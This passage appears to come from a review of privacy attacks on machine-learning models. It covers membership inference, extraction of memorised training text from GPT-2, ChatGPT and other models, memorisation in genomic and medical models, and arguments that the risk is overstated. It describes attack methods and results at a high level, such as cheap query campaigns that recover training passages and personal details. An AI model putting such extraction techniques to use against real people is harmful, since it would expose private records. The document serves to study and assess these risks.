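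Larger models were not safer in general, because they had also trained on more text. When all models trained on the same 8.3 million documents, the attack's success rose steadily with model size. Training repeatedly on the same text also helped the attack. For a 44-million-parameter model, training twice on half the text gave an AUC of 0.744, versus 0.620 for training once on all of it. Ten passes over the data raised a larger model's AUC from 0.573 to 0.797, although the extra passes did not help the attack at the lowest false-alarm rates.

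Hayes and colleagues then took the 1,000 documents that LiRA most strongly identified as training data for a 140-million-parameter model. Of these, 713 were in the training data, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of each document and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. Even for the easiest of the 713, this was only about 1 in 100,000, so an attacker would need around 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing those tokens. An outsider with a copy of a document could therefore get some evidence that the model was trained on it, but someone without a copy would have almost no chance of getting the document from the model.

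These models were small by current standards, and most were trained on each document only once. Text that appears many times in the training data is much easier to extract.

### Extraction from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues planted random sequences, such as made-up identity numbers, in the training text of language models. They then ranked all the possible sequences by how likely the trained model considered them. If there are $R$ possibilities, the planted sequence's exposure is

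$$\log_2 R - \log_2(\text{rank}).$$

For a random nine-digit number, $R$ is a billion. If the true number ranks first, its exposure is about 30 bits, and an attacker's first guess is right. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is about 20 bits, and the attacker needs 1,000 guesses instead of the half a billion or so needed on average without the model. The models began memorising the planted sequences early in training, and common remedies for overfitting did not stop them. Training with differential privacy prevented the memorisation but made the models less accurate.

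Two years later, Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on web pages. They checked 1,800 suspicious outputs and confirmed that 604 contained memorised text. Much of this was harmless, such as news stories and software licences, but 46 examples were mainly about named individuals outside the news, and 32 contained contact details such as phone numbers and email addresses. Together, these were about 13% of the 604. Some of the extracted text appeared in only one training document.

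In a 2023 attack on ChatGPT, published in 2025, Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 different passages of training text. About 17% of the outputs they tested for personal information contained some that the model had memorised. These figures come from outputs that an attacker chose or provoked, so they don't measure how much of the training data was personal or how often an ordinary user would see any of it.

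Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* that the amount of text attackers can extract grows roughly with the logarithm of the model's size, the number of copies in the training data and the length of the prompt. Going from 10 copies to 100 therefore adds about as much as going from 1 to 10. Removing duplicates from the training data cut models' output of memorised text to about a tenth.

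### How long a match has to be

A model can also produce a sentence from its training data without having memorised it, because the sentence is predictable or because the prompt reveals it. In an extreme case, a chatbot will copy any text that follows the words "repeat after me".

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, deal with this by running the same test on text that the model can't have memorised. They tested OLMo 2 32B, a language model whose training data are public, on 10,000 Wikipedia passages. Half came from entries in the training data and half from entries written after the training cut-off. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued the passage correctly.

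| Length of continuation | Reproduced from the training data | Rate expected for text outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

So the model's performance on text it has never seen accounts for about a quarter of the apparent extraction at 10 tokens and almost none at 50 tokens.

Research on extraction usually counts only matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, according to Cooper (2026) in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Cooper criticises a paper that reported models reproducing up to 85–90% of some books, because it counted matches of only five words, collected from about 100 times as much text as the book contained. That paper does also report some real extraction, with matches hundreds of words long.

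A 37-word rule is a poor fit for personal data, though. A phone number is only a few tokens long, but nobody would guess a random ten-digit number. An email address made from someone's name and employer is easy to guess, so a model that produces it may not have memorised it. A better test for short secrets like these is how often a model trained without the person's data would get them right.

### Memorised text that nobody could extract

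Cooper and colleagues also tested how much of several books Llama 3.1 70B had memorised. They compared each book from its training data with a newer one by the same author. After removing the newer book's quotations from older works, they counted a 50-token passage of the older book as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage of the newer one. By this test, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, just over half of *The Hunger Games* and a little under a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*.

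Most of these passages would never appear in practice. The baselines were between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. To be 95% sure of seeing a passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$, an attacker would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, the extractable share of *The Da Vinci Code* falls to 12.3%, or 18.7% if small differences are allowed. Cooper and colleagues propose reserving the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes both tests.

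An estimate of how much a model has memorised can therefore greatly overstate how much an outsider could read from it. The other passages are still not private, because someone who already has one could use the unusually high probability the model assigns it as evidence that it was in the training data, which is a form of membership inference.

The ease of extracting bestsellers is also a bad guide to the ease of extracting medical records, because bestsellers are widely quoted and copied online. A doctor's note that appears once in the training data is probably much harder to extract.

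### What comes out in ordinary use

Extraction studies usually prompt the model with the start of a training document, which most users would never do. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared this kind of prompt with other inputs. They tested two related models with 7 billion parameters and one with 32 billion, and searched the full training data for matches. The table gives the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text, as a range over the models and datasets.

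| Input | Outputs with a long match |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| Sentence from a source similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| First 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

With natural sentences, long matches were rare, occurring in 0.4% of replies. At that rate, a public service would produce 4,000 matches in every million replies. Few would interest someone looking for private information, since the longest matches for natural sentences were mostly Bible passages, reading-comprehension texts and repetitive loops.

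The models reproduced a surprising amount of text with no input. For the 32-billion-parameter model, 72 of the 100 matches that Barmina and colleagues inspected were coding exercises or other code, and for one of the smaller models about half were licences and code. Most of this text appeared many times in the training data, but some didn't. When that smaller model had no input, 6.6% of its outputs contained a long passage that occurred only once in the training data, compared with 5.1% when the input was the start of a document. So giving a model the beginnings of random documents doesn't reveal the most it might reproduce.

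These were all base models, which continue text and have had no further training to act as assistants. That training could raise or lower the rates. The inputs were also not questions from real users, who might name a person or document.

### Genomes, medical records and small datasets

The hospital is more likely to fine-tune an existing model on its own records than to train a large one from scratch. Domingo-Ferrer notes that membership attacks work far better on fine-tuning data than on pretraining data. This is consistent with Jebreel and Sánchez's finding that pretraining protected the photos, because their results compare fine-tuning a pretrained model with training a new one on the small dataset alone. Fine-tuning is the safer of those two options for the hospital, but its records are still more exposed than a typical web page among the billions used in pretraining.

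Nemecek and colleagues tested DNA models, which predict genetic sequences much as language models predict text. They fine-tuned four models on 1,000 short sequences plus 100 random ones, each planted between 1 and 20 times. They then gave each model the start of a planted sequence and tried to recover the rest.

| Model | Parameters | Recovered after 1 copy | Recovered after 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
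| Small model built for the test | 12.9 million | 8–12% | 88–100% |
| DNABERT-2 | 117 million | 12–15% | 12–15% |
| Evo, with real genomes | 7 billion | 100% | 100% |

The fourth model, HyenaDNA, reached 18–40% after 20 copies. Evo recovered every planted sequence even though its fine-tuning changed only a small set of added parameters, so fine-tuning this way doesn't prevent memorisation. Evo was by far the largest model, but it also differed from the others in design and training, so size may not be the only reason.

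Membership attacks on the four models had AUCs of 0.70 to 0.79. None of the data came from patients. The real genomes came from a bacterium, yeast, and a benchmark collection of several species. The planted sequences were also random, which may make them easier to distinguish from the rest of the data than one person's genome would be. But the datasets were about as small as those of many medical studies, and a leaked genome would be serious because people can't change their DNA and share much of it with relatives.

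There is less evidence on clinical text. Nemecek and colleagues report that an earlier attack on a language model fine-tuned on electronic health records revealed limited but measurable membership leakage. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with invented medical records, removing names, addresses and other identifiers before fine-tuning gave little protection because the planted drug names stayed in the records. The models learned these names about as well as before, especially if a record appeared many times. For one of the two models, privacy scores were slightly worse than with ordinary fine-tuning.

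### The case that the risk is overstated

Domingo-Ferrer concludes from the literature that privacy attacks on models are mostly less worrying than they sound. In his example, Alice wants to know whether her neighbour Neil was in a model's training data. She knows a few facts about him, such as his age, job and postcode. If she discovers that a record with those details was in the data, it may belong to somebody else who shares them. She can rule this out only if the dataset covers the entire population, but then she already knew that Neil was in it. She could still try to learn his income, but if the matching records have very different incomes, she can't tell which is his. Training sets rarely cover a whole population, and people with the same age and postcode often earn different amounts, so she will seldom learn anything for certain.

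This is a good argument against an attacker who knows only a few common facts, but not against one who has Mr X's X-ray or genome, which is effectively unique to him. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, reply that attacks that assume this much knowledge are contrived. That objection is fair if the attacker is a nosy neighbour, but less fair if it is an insurer or another clinic that already holds his scans.

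The point about complete datasets also depends on what the population is. A registry of everyone with HIV in a region is complete for that population, but finding Neil in it would still reveal his diagnosis to someone who didn't know it.

Domingo-Ferrer's other main argument is that no membership attack in the review met four practical requirements at once. Jebreel and colleagues set them out as follows:

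- The model is at most 10 percentage points more accurate on its training data than on new data.
- Its accuracy is within 5% of the best available.
- At least 95% of the people the attack flags are members, if 10% of the candidates are, and the false-alarm rate is close to zero.
- The attack costs less than training the model did.

The first two are reasonable, since few people would deploy a model that failed them. The third is a high standard. An insurer might raise someone's premium on much weaker evidence, and a rumour can start without any proof. The fourth rules out LiRA for models of any size, because LiRA needs many reference models. Training them is a real obstacle for an attacker who wants to test a model with billions of parameters, but a company could probably afford to train 256 of them for the hospital's network, which has only 1.5 million parameters.

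Attacks on outliers have had mixed results. Long and colleagues found 16 handwritten digits for which 93.4% of their attack's "in" answers were right, in models that barely overfitted. But each digit was in the training data of half the models they tested. If only 10% of the candidates had been in the data, the same error rates would have made about 61% of those answers right, well short of the requirement. Knolle and colleagues' attacks on medical models, however, were nearly always right for a few patients. Jebreel and colleagues accept that some records can remain vulnerable in models that don't overfit, and a requirement based on an attack's overall precision can miss them.

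Domingo-Ferrer also objects that planted random sequences give too pessimistic a picture, because they are likely to be outliers. The objection holds for the typical patient, but a patient with a very rare disease is also an outlier.

Domingo-Ferrer's case is weakest against verbatim extraction, which the four requirements don't cover. If a language model outputs a person's name and phone number, it doesn't matter whether its training data covered the whole population. He compares guessing a record with 64 or more unpredictable bits to guessing a cryptographic key, but in extraction the attacker doesn't have to guess those bits because the model outputs them. The same calculation also weakens his case, because it implies that a correct output of that kind is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

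An attacker who has never seen the training data may be unable to tell a real record from an invented one. Cooper and colleagues' baselines don't fully solve this, since they work best for a researcher who already has the text. In many cases, though, an attacker could check a name and phone number by calling.

The evidence supports Domingo-Ferrer's conclusion for typical records in a well-trained classifier, where even LiRA finds very few members, but not for unusual patients, small fine-tuning datasets or text that a generative model was trained on many times.

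### What a failed attack leaves open

A successful attack proves that a particular model leaks, if the researchers have ruled out luck, predictable text and hints in the prompt. It doesn't prove that every useful model must leak, because a different training method might have produced an equally useful model without the same weakness.

A failed attack proves much less than a successful one, because another prompt might still extract the passage. Cooper and colleagues therefore make no claim about passages that fall below their threshold. In the DNA models, the results depended heavily on the choice of attack. Few planted sequences could be extracted from DNABERT-2, but they were much more predictable to the model than new ones, so a test of predictability clearly detected them. The small model built for the experiment showed almost no difference in predictability, yet nearly all the planted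 sequences could be extracted after 20 copies.

Later changes to a model can also bring back information that seemed to be gone. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models on pairs of names and email addresses, then on unrelated text until the models recalled fewer of the addresses. Further fine-tuning without the real addresses raised the share that could be recovered by 6 to 21 percentage points in six models. In one comparison, recovery rose from 42% to 63% in a model that had seen the addresses but didn't rise in a matching model that hadn't, so the gain wasn't just better guessing. The effect was much weaker when names and addresses had no obvious connection, and also after training designed to remove the information.

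If the hospital attacks its own pneumonia model and recovers nothing, it has learned only that those attacks fail on that version. The test is still worth running, because if an attack succeeds, the hospital should not release the model. But if it publishes the model file, outsiders can keep a copy, fine-tune it and try every attack that anyone invents later.
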